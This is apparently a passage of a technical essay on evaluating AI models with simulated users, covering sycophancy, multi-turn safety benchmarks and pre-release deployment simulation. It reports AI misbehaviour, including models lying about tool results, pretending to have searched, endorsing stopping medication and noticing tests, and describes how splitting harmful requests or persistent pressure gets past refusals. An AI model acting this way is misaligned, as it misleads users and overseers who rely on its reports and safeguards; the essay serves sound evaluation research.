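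A sycophantic model may also endorse a false belief from the start. Suppose it tells Marek that he can safely stop his tablets at once because he feels well. A real Marek would probably be relieved. A simulated Marek who knows about withdrawal might object, giving the model a chance to correct itself that it wouldn't get in real use. If it does correct itself and the judge looks only at the last reply, the test will miss the failure.

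Huang thought of this analysis only after collecting the data, and the model that judged correctness belongs to the same family as Luna. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged 150 of the challenges instead, Luna still pushed back twice as often against incorrect ones as against correct ones (50 percent compared with 25). But real users now showed a similar pattern at lower rates (27 percent compared with 14), so they may respond to mistakes more than the table suggests.

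### Limiting what a simulated user knows

Huang tried two ways to make Luna react more like a person. The first was to show it what three real users had written after similar replies with the same stance. Its pushback rate then fell to a more realistic level, about 24 percent, but still didn't differ between challenges and endorsements, and showing it messages chosen at random worked just as well.

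The second was to tell Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed. In 360 conversations, this raised $D$ by 11 points, and Luna's stance effect became about as large as real users'. But the gap between its pushback against incorrect and correct replies shrank only from 41 to 31 points, short of Huang's target of halving it. Luna corrected its own supposed beliefs less often. Its pushback after incorrect endorsements fell from 56.6 to 41.3 percent, but it disputed incorrect challenges almost as much as before. Since the new instruction described the reaction Huang was measuring, Luna may have followed it without behaving any more like someone who knows less.

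Even in a much simpler setting, a model told to act less knowledgeable often fails to do so. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had six language models take reading tests as Norwegian ten- and eleven-year-olds and reminded them that such pupils sometimes make mistakes. Real pupils answered 69 percent of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 96 and 98.5 percent. Newer models performed no more like children than older ones.

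Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could use. It read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and had to answer from those facts after the program removed the text. This reduced the gap between its average score and the pupils' from 27 to 30 points to between 3 and 13. They also tried changing correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched, but the questions the simulated pupils found hard then had almost no relation to those real pupils found hard. With the memory limit, the correlation between simulated and real difficulty was higher, at 0.22 to 0.38, but still well below the 0.90 between two groups of real pupils.

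It would be harder to impose such a limit on Marek, because an evaluator can remove a text from the model's context but not what the model learned about sertraline during training. Marek should also learn during the conversation. Once the assistant has explained withdrawal, he can reasonably mention it. The simulators that *KnowSim* (2026) uses for comparison keep no separate record of what the user learns, and even the most detailed profile describes only what the user knows at the start.

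### Users who leave

Users can also react to a reply by leaving the conversation. Huang's main figures cover only conversations in which both the real and the simulated user replied. In a random sample of 300 that included departures and counted them as no pushback, $D$ was −17 points. Real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, and Luna did the reverse. If Marek tends to leave when the assistant warns him, the later turns of real conversations will come disproportionately from cases where it didn't warn him. A simulator that always stays will produce a different mix.

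Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied how willingness to continue fades, using 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid. At three points in each sampled conversation, Chen had a language model write the parent's next message from the real conversation up to that point. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy.

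Simulated customers showed more interest than real ones, mainly in conversations where the real customer never bought. For example, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. In the conversations without a purchase, 25.1 percent of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 percent of simulated ones. Messages considering a purchase made up 21.9 percent of real messages and 40.1 percent of simulated ones.

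Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. Its average error shrank from 0.24 steps too interested to 0.04 steps too reluctant. But it was still 0.10 steps too interested when the real customer didn't buy, and was now 0.19 steps too reluctant when they did. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the simulator had no information about who would eventually buy. If half of real customers with the same conversation history write "Busy" and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and later buy, a perfect simulator would write each message half the time. It would then seem too interested compared with the customers who left and too reluctant compared with the buyers. The instructed simulator shows this pattern. Chen's sample contained about as many buyers as non-buyers,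 and when the two groups are weighted by their real numbers, the instructed simulator's average error is only about 0.02 steps. It may still be wrong in other ways, but this comparison doesn't show that the instruction failed.

Chen's results for different sales tactics are better evidence of how an agent's actions affect users, because they depend on what the agent had just done and not on what happened later. After a sales pitch, real customers considered buying in 45 percent of their messages, and simulated customers in 75 percent. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. Pitching therefore looked much more persuasive with simulated customers than it was with real ones. These figures are for the simulator without the extra instruction. They all come from one company, and models assigned all the labels. Chen also compared messages only at points where the real customer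 had written something, so the study measures fading interest but not whether customers leave.

### When the simulated person changes

A different reply can also change who the simulated user is. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of two health coaches, each talking to a simulated 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in everyday language. To keep the conversation coherent, the language model simulating the men may make the first a serious athlete and the second someone who hardly moves. If the second man is more satisfied, he may have had the better coach or may just be easier to please.

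Lin and colleagues call this *user drift*. Let $L$ be the traits the evaluator specified, $X$ all the user's traits, and $A$ the assistant version. In an experiment that randomly assigns people to assistant versions, $P(X \mid L)$ is the same for both versions. In a simulation, the user's unspecified traits follow $P(X \mid A, L)$, which can differ between versions. Two target models may therefore be tested with different patients even though the evaluator gave both simulators the same instructions.

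Evaluators can test simulated users by asking them about something the assistant cannot have changed. Lin and colleagues had simulated users discuss a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticised it. The researchers then asked the users about their race, citizenship and political views in separate continuations of the same conversation. Two groups of real people, randomly assigned to the two versions of the assistant, should differ in their answers only by chance. The simulated groups' answers often differed, and the size of the difference varied a lot between models. An evaluator could ask Marek about his age, education or medical training after conversations with each target model.

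Specifying more traits often reduced the drift, but the choice of traits mattered. In a survey version of the experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the drift for several models, while questions closely related to the task later reduced it. One model showed little improvement with books and films. The simulated responses weren't compared with real people's responses to the two assistants, so less drift doesn't prove that the estimated effects were correct.

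Profiles taken from old conversations can cause a related error. An evaluator might label a user "easily frustrated" because they ended a logged conversation angry, although the old assistant had provoked them. Tennenholtz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a shopping assistant that can recommend either of two products. Customers buy one 80 percent of the time when the assistant recommends it, and the other 20 percent. The old assistant recommended both equally often, so half the logged conversations end in a purchase. If a simulator learns from labels that record whether the customer bought, and draws those labels in the same proportions as the logs, its simulated customers will still buy half the time from a new assistant that always recommends the better product, while real customers would buy 80 percent of the time.

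Setting the simulated user's traits before the conversation starts avoids this error. Tennenholtz and colleagues also suggest updating the user's state at each turn based on the conversation so far, so that an impatient Marek becomes angry only if the assistant gives him a reason.

### A helpful assistant and a bad one

The most direct way to test effect fidelity is to change the assistant and see whether real and simulated users change in the same way. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) did this at Google with two shopping assistants, one helpful and the other instructed to be confusing and tangential and given a worse product search. The 897 paid participants held 4,146 conversations, each randomly routed to one of the two assistants, and afterwards rated how they had felt at every turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful assistant and 0.16 with the other, while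 average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23 respectively.

The researchers then built three simulators. The first had only written instructions, which included permission to quit if annoyed. The second was also given similar real conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on real conversations. For the main test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good assistant. When paired with the bad one, they showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations, as real users had. The simulator with only instructions largely failed to adapt and, as Meshi and Goldman (2026) put it in Google's blog post on *ConvApparel*, stayed "unnaturally polite and patient".

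None of the three simulators sounded human. A trained classifier rated how real their conversations seemed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.004. Even a simple program that looked only at single words and word pairs separated real from simulated conversations 92 percent of the time. So a simulator can be easy to recognize and still react in roughly the same direction as real users.

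Real examples helped here although they had failed with Luna, possibly because the ConvApparel simulator was given whole conversations, while Luna was given single messages. Becoming frustrated with useless answers may also be easier to learn than deciding when to defend a belief. ConvApparel tested only one kind of bad assistant, in one kind of shop, and a model rated the simulated users' frustration. On the real conversations, that model's ratings overstated the difference between the assistants and agreed only weakly with what participants said they had felt, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

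Logs from a single assistant allow a narrower version of this test. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates people working with coding agents, looks for an action the real user objected to, such as a change they later had reversed. If the agent avoids that action in a replay, the simulated user should have no reason to object. For Marek, the evaluator could find a reply that annoyed a real patient, remove the annoying part, and see whether the simulated patient still complains.

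A simulator can also depend on the assistant's replies in ways that people don't. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), the same simulated user completed 62.8 percent of its tasks correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8 percent when the assistant repeated the details of what it had just tried, which served as the simulated user's memory. When the simulator kept its own record, the standard deviation of its results across five assistant styles fell from 12.4 to 2.0 points. Without such a record, a target model that repeats Marek's dose and dates in every reply could face a more consistent simulated patient than one that doesn't.

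## How added turns and the choice of simulator change the score

Suppose a target model gives an unsafe reply to 5 percent of single messages, and at least one unsafe reply in 20 percent of five-turn dialogues. It is tempting to conclude that conversation makes the model less safe. But a five-turn dialogue also gives it five chances to fail. If each reply is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of at least one unsafe reply among $k$ is

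$$F_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each of five replies has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is $1-0.95^5$, or 22.6 percent. The model in the example fails in slightly fewer of its dialogues than that, so they provide no evidence that it behaves worse in conversation.

Other things may change along with the number of replies when an evaluator expands a seed prompt, and each needs its own control:

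| What changes | Control |
|---|---|
| The model has more chances to fail | Sample several replies to the seed prompt alone, and count a failure if any of them is unsafe |
| The user gives more information | Put the content of all the user's messages into one prompt |
| The request changes | Check that the dialogue still asks for the same thing as the seed, with the same risk |
| The history gets longer | Put harmless exchanges of the same length before the seed |

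### More chances to fail

Repeated sampling is better than the formula because some seeds are riskier than others. Suppose a model always fails on 5 of 100 seeds and never on the other 95. Its single-turn failure rate is 5 percent, and it stays at 5 percent however many replies the evaluator samples. If the model instead has a 5 percent chance of failing on every seed, five samples raise the rate to 22.6 percent. Real models fall somewhere in between. For $n$ seeds with failure probabilities $p_i$ and an average of $\bar{p}$,

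$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The right-hand side is therefore an upper limit on the failure rate that extra chances alone can produce. If a multi-turn failure rate is above this limit, something else must be contributing, and if it is below, something else may still be.

The ceiling makes it possible to check a published result without new samples. Averaged over ten target models, *CompanionSafe* found unsafe behaviour in 9.8 percent of one-turn dialogues, 19.7 percent at three turns, 25.1 percent at five and 28.1 percent at seven. Half of the models appear here with their ceilings:

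| Target model | Unsafe at one turn | Unsafe at seven turns | Ceiling for seven chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 17.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 84.0% |

Nine of the ten models are below their ceilings at every length. The tenth, MiniMax-M3, is above its ceiling at three, five and seven turns, but by amounts that sampling error could explain. Longer tests find more failures, and in that sense *CompanionSafe* is right to conclude that multi-turn interaction exposes greater risk. But the totals don't show that a model becomes more likely to fail as the conversation continues.

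The timing of the failures is more informative. Among the unsafe seven-turn dialogues, 16.4 percent first became unsafe at the first reply, 40.0 percent at the second or third, 27.6 percent at the fourth or fifth, and 15.9 percent at the sixth or seventh. These shares imply that a dialogue that was still safe had about a 4.6 percent chance of failing at the first reply, 6.1 percent at each of the next two, 4.7 percent at each of the fourth and fifth, and 3.0 percent at each of the last two.

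The least safe models fail early, so the remaining dialogues come increasingly from safer ones, and the later fall in the rate doesn't show that any model became safer. This sorting would have pushed the rate down, so the rise from 4.6 to 6.1 percent after the first reply is probably real. However, the rise may come from the simulated user, which is told to apply pressure and may not start until its second message.

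The first reply also failed less than half as often in seven-turn dialogues (4.6 percent) as in one-turn dialogues (9.8 percent), although no conversation preceded it in either case. The two sets of dialogues are separate, and a simulated user with only one message may put all its pressure into it. Or the judge may cite only the worst replies when it reads seven. In either case, the one-turn test differs from the first turn of the seven-turn test. Repeated sampling would avoid this problem if the evaluator sampled seven replies to each opening message from the seven-turn dialogues.

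### More information, or a different request

In some tests the rise is far too large for extra chances to explain. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) present HarmAmp, a benchmark of harmful projects that a user pursues over several messages. They took harmful single prompts from existing benchmarks and had a language model divide each into a plan averaging about four steps. A simulated user then followed the plan, adapting each message to the target model's last reply. For comparison, they also gave the target model the whole harmful objective in one message.

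On 132 test scenarios, replacing the single message with the dialogue raised the failure rate from 9.9 to 86.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.8 to 42.4 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 0 to 14.4 percent for GPT-5-mini. With independent chances to fail, each at the single-message rate, Llama would need about 19 to reach its dialogue rate, and Qwen about 72. Qwen's single-message rate is based on one failure, but even at a true rate of 4 percent it would need 13 or 14 chances. The evidence for GPT-5-mini is weaker, because a model with no failures in 132 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 2 percent, which would rise to roughly 8 percent over four chances.

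Guo and colleagues conclude that harm building up over several turns is a distinct threat. Their result shows that a model can refuse a project and still help with its parts. Developers need to know this because a malicious user can also split up a request. It is less clear whether the conversation itself is responsible. The single message states the aim openly, while the messages in the dialogue may look less harmful individually. The model might help with the same four requests if it received them together in one message.

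An evaluator could test whether a harmful answer depends on the earlier turns by joining the user's messages into one prompt, as Laban and colleagues did with ordinary tasks, or by sending the last request with no history. If the model still gives the harmful answer, the earlier turns were not needed.

A language model rewrote 242 of HarmAmp's 432 malicious scenarios because the originals didn't require enough steps or a specific enough result. The researchers verified the screening, but a rewritten scenario may still be more or less dangerous than the prompt it came from, a form of semantic drift. A model's score on HarmAmp therefore shouldn't be compared with its published score on the original prompts.

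Guo and colleagues kept only scenarios that naturally divide into at least three stages and in which a language model provides substantial help, so the gap between the single message and the dialogue may be smaller for harmful requests in general. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on one source of prompts. With scenarios built from a separate benchmark, Llama failed in 73 percent of dialogues and Qwen in 38 percent.

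A seed-fidelity check is impossible if the single-turn and multi-turn tests share no seeds. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on 715 single messages and 100 scripted four-turn dialogues. Both sets cover the same ten kinds of risk, such as mental health, privacy and meeting strangers offline, but with different cases. A judge model scored each reply or whole dialogue from −2 (clearly enabling the risk) to +2 (safe and helpful).

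The models' rankings on single messages and on dialogues had a correlation of 0.732. GLM-4-32B, for example, rose from sixth on single messages to first on dialogues, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, so the two rankings could be nearly the same or only loosely related.

Wang and colleagues state that the difference in average scores is not a causal estimate of adding turns, and the same caution applies to the rankings. A model's rank may have changed because it handles conversation differently, because the dialogues cover different situations, or because 100 cases are too few to rank 13 models precisely. One could measure the last two effects by splitting the single messages at random into two sets, one with 100 cases, and correlating the models' rankings on the two sets. If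 that correlation is also about 0.73, there is no sign that conversation changes the ranking.

The ranking also depends on which dialogues the test includes. Wang and colleagues wrote ten dialogues for each of ten ways in which earlier turns can create a risk. In one group, the user builds a relationship with the model and later appeals to its loyalty. GLM-4-32B, which ranked first on dialogues overall, partly or clearly enabled the risk in six of these ten dialogues, while InternLM2.5-20B, which ranked third, did so in four. Ten dialogues are too few to show which model is better under this kind of pressure, but a test with more dialogues of this kind might rank the two models differently.

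### A longer history

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports the most striking decline over a long conversation. The study tested three open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, with a simulated user that keeps pursuing one harmful aim. A safety classifier labelled each reply. Depth is the number of messages after the first, so a conversation of depth 101 contains 51 replies by the target model.

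The share of safe replies was 85 to 100 percent at the start, 38 to 61 percent at the sixth reply, and 15 to 44 percent at the fifty-first. Each rate covers only the replies at that depth, so the number of replies in a dialogue doesn't directly skew it.

It can still do so indirectly if failures persist. Suppose that after a safe reply the next one always has a 15 percent chance of being unsafe, and that after an unsafe reply the model has only a 5 percent chance of returning to a safe one. If the first reply is safe 85 percent of the time, the share of safe replies at position $n$ is

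$$s_n = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.8^n$$

This gives 85 percent at the first reply, 45 percent at the sixth and 25 percent at the fifty-first, within the ranges that Salmani and Lewis found. The percentage falls because each additional reply is another chance to fail and the model rarely recovers, even though this imaginary model never becomes easier to push into a *first* failure. To distinguish this pattern from a gradual weakening, an evaluator would measure the chance of a first failure at each depth among the conversations that are still safe, and separately measure how often the model recovers. Salmani and Lewis recommend that future evaluations consider both the time to the first unsafe reply and recovery.

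In their experiment, the length of the history, the user's repeated requests and the model's earlier replies change together, and they say they cannot separate these effects. Putting fifty harmless exchanges before the request would isolate the effect of length. To separate the other two, an evaluator could keep the user's repeated requests but replace the model's unsafe replies in the history with refusals.

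Salmani and Lewis have some evidence that the decline isn't just a response to harsher messages. Late in the long conversations, the classifier labelled around half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, yet the target model's replies kept getting worse. They suggest that the model's earlier concessions may make further ones more likely. They also note that a message can look harmless by itself and still pursue the harmful aim, for instance by asking for more detail about something the model has already explained.

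The study used only two seed prompts, one about specialized medical advice and one about weapons. For the long conversations, it ran each prompt with each model 2,500 times, varying the random numbers that determine the wording. The results are therefore fairly precise for those two prompts but provide little evidence about others. Results differed considerably even between these two. At the greatest depth, Llama's replies were safe 22 percent of the time with one prompt and 44 percent with the other.

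The simulated user was also another copy of the target model, so each model was tested with a different simulated user. A model that is good at finding new ways to ask would make itself look less safe. For this reason, Salmani and Lewis don't use the results to rank the models.

### Changing only the simulated user

An evaluator can also keep the seeds and the target model the same and change who plays the user. Three studies compare simulated users with each other or with people. They provide useful evidence, but they measure whether an assistant completes a task or how users rate the assistant, not safety.

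In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent throughout their experiment on τ-bench, which tests how an AI agent handles customer-service requests under a company's rules. On 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0 percent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Two other simulators gave results in between. Changing the simulated customer alone therefore produced a difference of nearly nine points, as large as many differences between competing models.

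The researchers then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the customer's place on 18 of the tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, defined by how many times, from zero to five, GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts as both agent and customer. The average success rate with the simulated customer was therefore 50 percent by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2 percent, but the rates at individual levels of difficulty differed from those with the simulated customer by about 15 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. Where the simulated rate was 60 percent, the rate with people was 39.0 percent.

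The first of these gaps is probably exaggerated, because the simulated runs that define the levels are also the ones being compared with people. A task that succeeds 20 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of failing all five attempts, and its success rate would then tend to rise in a new set of runs even with the same simulator. This effect can't explain the second gap, because it would tend to move those tasks towards the overall simulated success rate of about 68 percent, and people's results were much lower than that.

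The agent's success rate varies at least as much among real users as among simulators. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator that matched the average success rate could therefore still be wrong for both groups.

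The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24 percent of those with people. In most of the remaining failures with people, the customer had made the mistake.

In a larger comparison, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues describe this as an "easy mode", in which simulated customers give complete information early, stay polite and rarely blame the agent for its mistakes. About 29 percent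 of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from GPT-4o.

Four simulators built specially to imitate people instead lowered the agent's success below its level with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of them, UserLM, often fails to convey the whole task, so an agent might never learn, for example, which item the customer wants to return.

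A simulator's ability to imitate people's style was largely separate from its ability to reproduce the agent's success rate with people. GPT-4o's style scored 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's, compared with 87.4 for one group of participants against another. Yet across tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by 9.6 points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. When the researchers gave another simulator instructions based on their findings about real customers, some of its habits became more realistic, but its average error in success rates on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

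Zhou and colleagues also warn that agreement between simulators can't replace a check with people. If most simulators are too cooperative, testing with several of them will give consistent results that are still too favourable.

*SimulatorArena* reports a more encouraging result for comparisons between assistants. It collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on maths problems or documents and then rated the assistants. GPT-4o played the same users, and another language model gave the ratings. When GPT-4o had only basic information about each user, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. When it had a detailed profile drawn from each person's conversation, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

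These correlations are high enough to be useful, but they don't show that a simulated user can rank the nine assistants almost correctly. Each is calculated from 27 averages, one for each assistant at each of three difficulty levels or with each of three document types. If all assistants get lower ratings on harder problems, that alone will produce some correlation. On documents, people rated all the assistants about equally except the two small Phi-3 models, so a simulator could do fairly well just by rating those two lower.

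*CompanionSafe* provides direct evidence about safety. It ran 130 of its scenarios with four different simulated users and the same judge. The table shows the percentage of dialogues that the judge found unsafe:

| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash as user | Gemini 2.5 Flash as user | GPT-5.6 Luna as user | GPT-4o mini as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1 | 36.7 | 23.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.1 | 1.5 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
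| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| All three | 18.7 | 15.2 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

The overall failure rate with the harshest simulated user was more than three times the rate with the mildest. GPT-4o mini was the least safe target with all four simulated users. The order of the other two targets reversed when GPT-5.6 Luna played the user, but they differed by only one failure (nine against eight), so this isn't good evidence of a real change in ranking.

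The researchers chose Gemini 3.8 Flash for their main experiment because it produced the most failures of the four candidates. This is reasonable for finding faults, but it means the 28.1 percent failure rate at seven turns comes from the harshest candidate.

### The direction of the error

Whether a simulated user makes a model look too safe or not safe enough depends on which dialogues it produces too often. For a given seed, let $w$ be the probability of a dialogue in the test divided by its probability in real use, and let $y$ be 1 if the judge finds the dialogue unsafe and 0 otherwise. If the simulated user never produces a dialogue that real users couldn't, then

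$$F_{\text{sim}} - F_{\text{real}} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, y)$$

where the covariance is over dialogues in real use. It is positive if the simulated user favours dialogues in which the model fails, and negative if it favours those in which the model succeeds.

A simulated user who states the danger clearly can make the model look safer. Suppose a target model gives bad advice in 2 percent of conversations if Marek volunteers that he has already stopped taking his tablets, and in 20 percent if he doesn't. If 30 percent of real patients like Marek volunteer this, the real failure rate is 14.6 percent. If 80 percent of simulated patients do, the measured rate is only 5.6 percent. This kind of error seems to be common, since the simulators in the τ-bench studies tended to supply information early. A simulated patient who knows enough medicine to object to false reassurance, as Huang's simulator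 often did, can also make the model look safer if the judge considers only the last reply.

A simulated user who never gives up can make the model look less safe than it is with real users. If every simulated user stays for five replies and each reply has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, 22.6 percent of conversations will contain an unsafe reply. If a third of the remaining real users leave after each reply, the rate is only 12.2 percent, because many conversations end before the fifth reply. The difference will be larger if the model also becomes more likely to give in when the user insists.

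These directions are tendencies, since repeated pressure can also make a model more cautious, and an explicit statement of danger helps only if the model responds to it properly. But when the direction is fairly clear, even an unrealistic test can be informative. If the model often fails with a simulated patient who volunteers every relevant fact, it will probably do no better with one who leaves them out. Its failure rate in real use is probably low if it almost never fails with a simulated patient who is as reticent as real ones but much more persistent.

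A simulated user may be both too forthcoming and too persistent, and the two errors can cancel in the average while reversing a ranking. Suppose model A misses facts the patient doesn't volunteer but isn't affected by persistence. Model B asks for the facts it needs but has a 5 percent chance of giving in at each reply. With real patients, A fails in 14.6 percent of conversations and B in 12.2 percent. With a simulated patient who has both faults, A fails in 5.6 percent and B in 22.6 percent. The average for the two models rises only from 13.4 to 14.1 percent, but A now ranks ahead of B, even though A fails more often with real patients.

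## Replaying real conversations instead

Evaluators with access to real conversations don't need a simulated user. They can cut a recorded conversation off after one of the user's messages, have the new model write the next reply, and judge that reply. Because real people wrote all the user turns, evaluators don't have to check whether the user sounds natural or knows too much.

In a replayed conversation, the assistant's earlier replies still come from another model, as in scripted tests with stored replies, although here real people were using that model. This doesn't affect the new model's first reply, because it has read only the user's question, but it does affect later replies. If the older model told a real user like Marek that he could stop his antidepressant, the new model has to answer whatever he wrote back.

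Let $D_{\text{old}}(h)$ be the share of replies that follow history $h$ when people use the old model, $D_{\text{new}}(h)$ the share when they use the new one, and $q(h)$ the probability that the new model's reply to $h$ is unsafe. The error of a replay is then

$$F_{\text{replay}} - F_{\text{real}} = \sum_h \big[D_{\text{old}}(h) - D_{\text{new}}(h)\big]\,q(h).$$

For example, suppose the new model's second reply is unsafe 10 percent of the time if the first reply approved of stopping, and 1 percent of the time otherwise. If the old model approved in 40 percent of conversations and the new one approves in 5 percent, the replay gives a failure rate of 4.6 percent for second replies, while the new model's real rate is about 1.5 percent.

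### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their version *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
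4. Fix a grading prompt for each behaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The last step makes the method useful as a standard of comparison, because the forecast can turn out to be wrong. However, this step checks the forecast against the graders' labels in real use. If a grader misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast can still match the labels.

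The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are kinds of harmful content or conduct, such as hate, unsafe help with self-harm, or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine include inventing facts, lying about tool results, and saying in the reasoning that the model is being tested. Each grader labelled only the final reply, so all the failure rates are per reply.

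Williams and colleagues publicly registered their predictions and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may first want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that were selected because they had led earlier models to misbehave and that cover nine of the behaviours. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one of the nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the Challenging Prompts did so in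 seven.

Part of this advantage comes from the extremism category. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from any of the four models, so they predicted no change each time and counted as wrong three times. Without this category, replay predicts the direction correctly in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. If smaller changes count as well, the scores are 17 and 16 out of 24. A test that never registers a behaviour has a real weakness, but the evidence that replay predicts direction better in the other eight categories is thin.

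The method also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off. The table shows six of them, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
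| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

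Across all 60 combinations of behaviour and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast would have a high correlation if it got the relative frequencies of the behaviours roughly right, because some are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

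The main registered test compared the method with this same assumption. It scored each forecast $p$ against the real outcome, in which the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ replies:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\Big]$$

A lower score is better, and forecasting that a fairly common behaviour will be very rare incurs a large penalty. Deployment simulation scored better than the assumption of no change on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse ($p = 0.66$ in a one-sided test). The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted strongly against deployment simulation, while lying about tools counted in its favour almost as much as fabricated facts counted against it.

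Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation was closer than that prediction to the real rate for eight. Looking at these behaviours separately is of limited use, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed a lot, and nobody knows before the release which ones those will be.

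A developer does know where the forecast departs from the current rate. For five behaviours, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was more than double or less than half GPT-5.2's rate. Three of these behaviours changed in the predicted direction. The other two, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, became more common although the forecast predicted a sharp fall. Comparing the simulated rates of both models, as the direction test does, is safer because a constant error in the simulation cancels out.

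Deployment simulation scored better than the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours ($p = 0.047$). The researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. They had also miscopied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the results less favourable to their method, and they report the results from before and after the changes.

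### Where the errors came from

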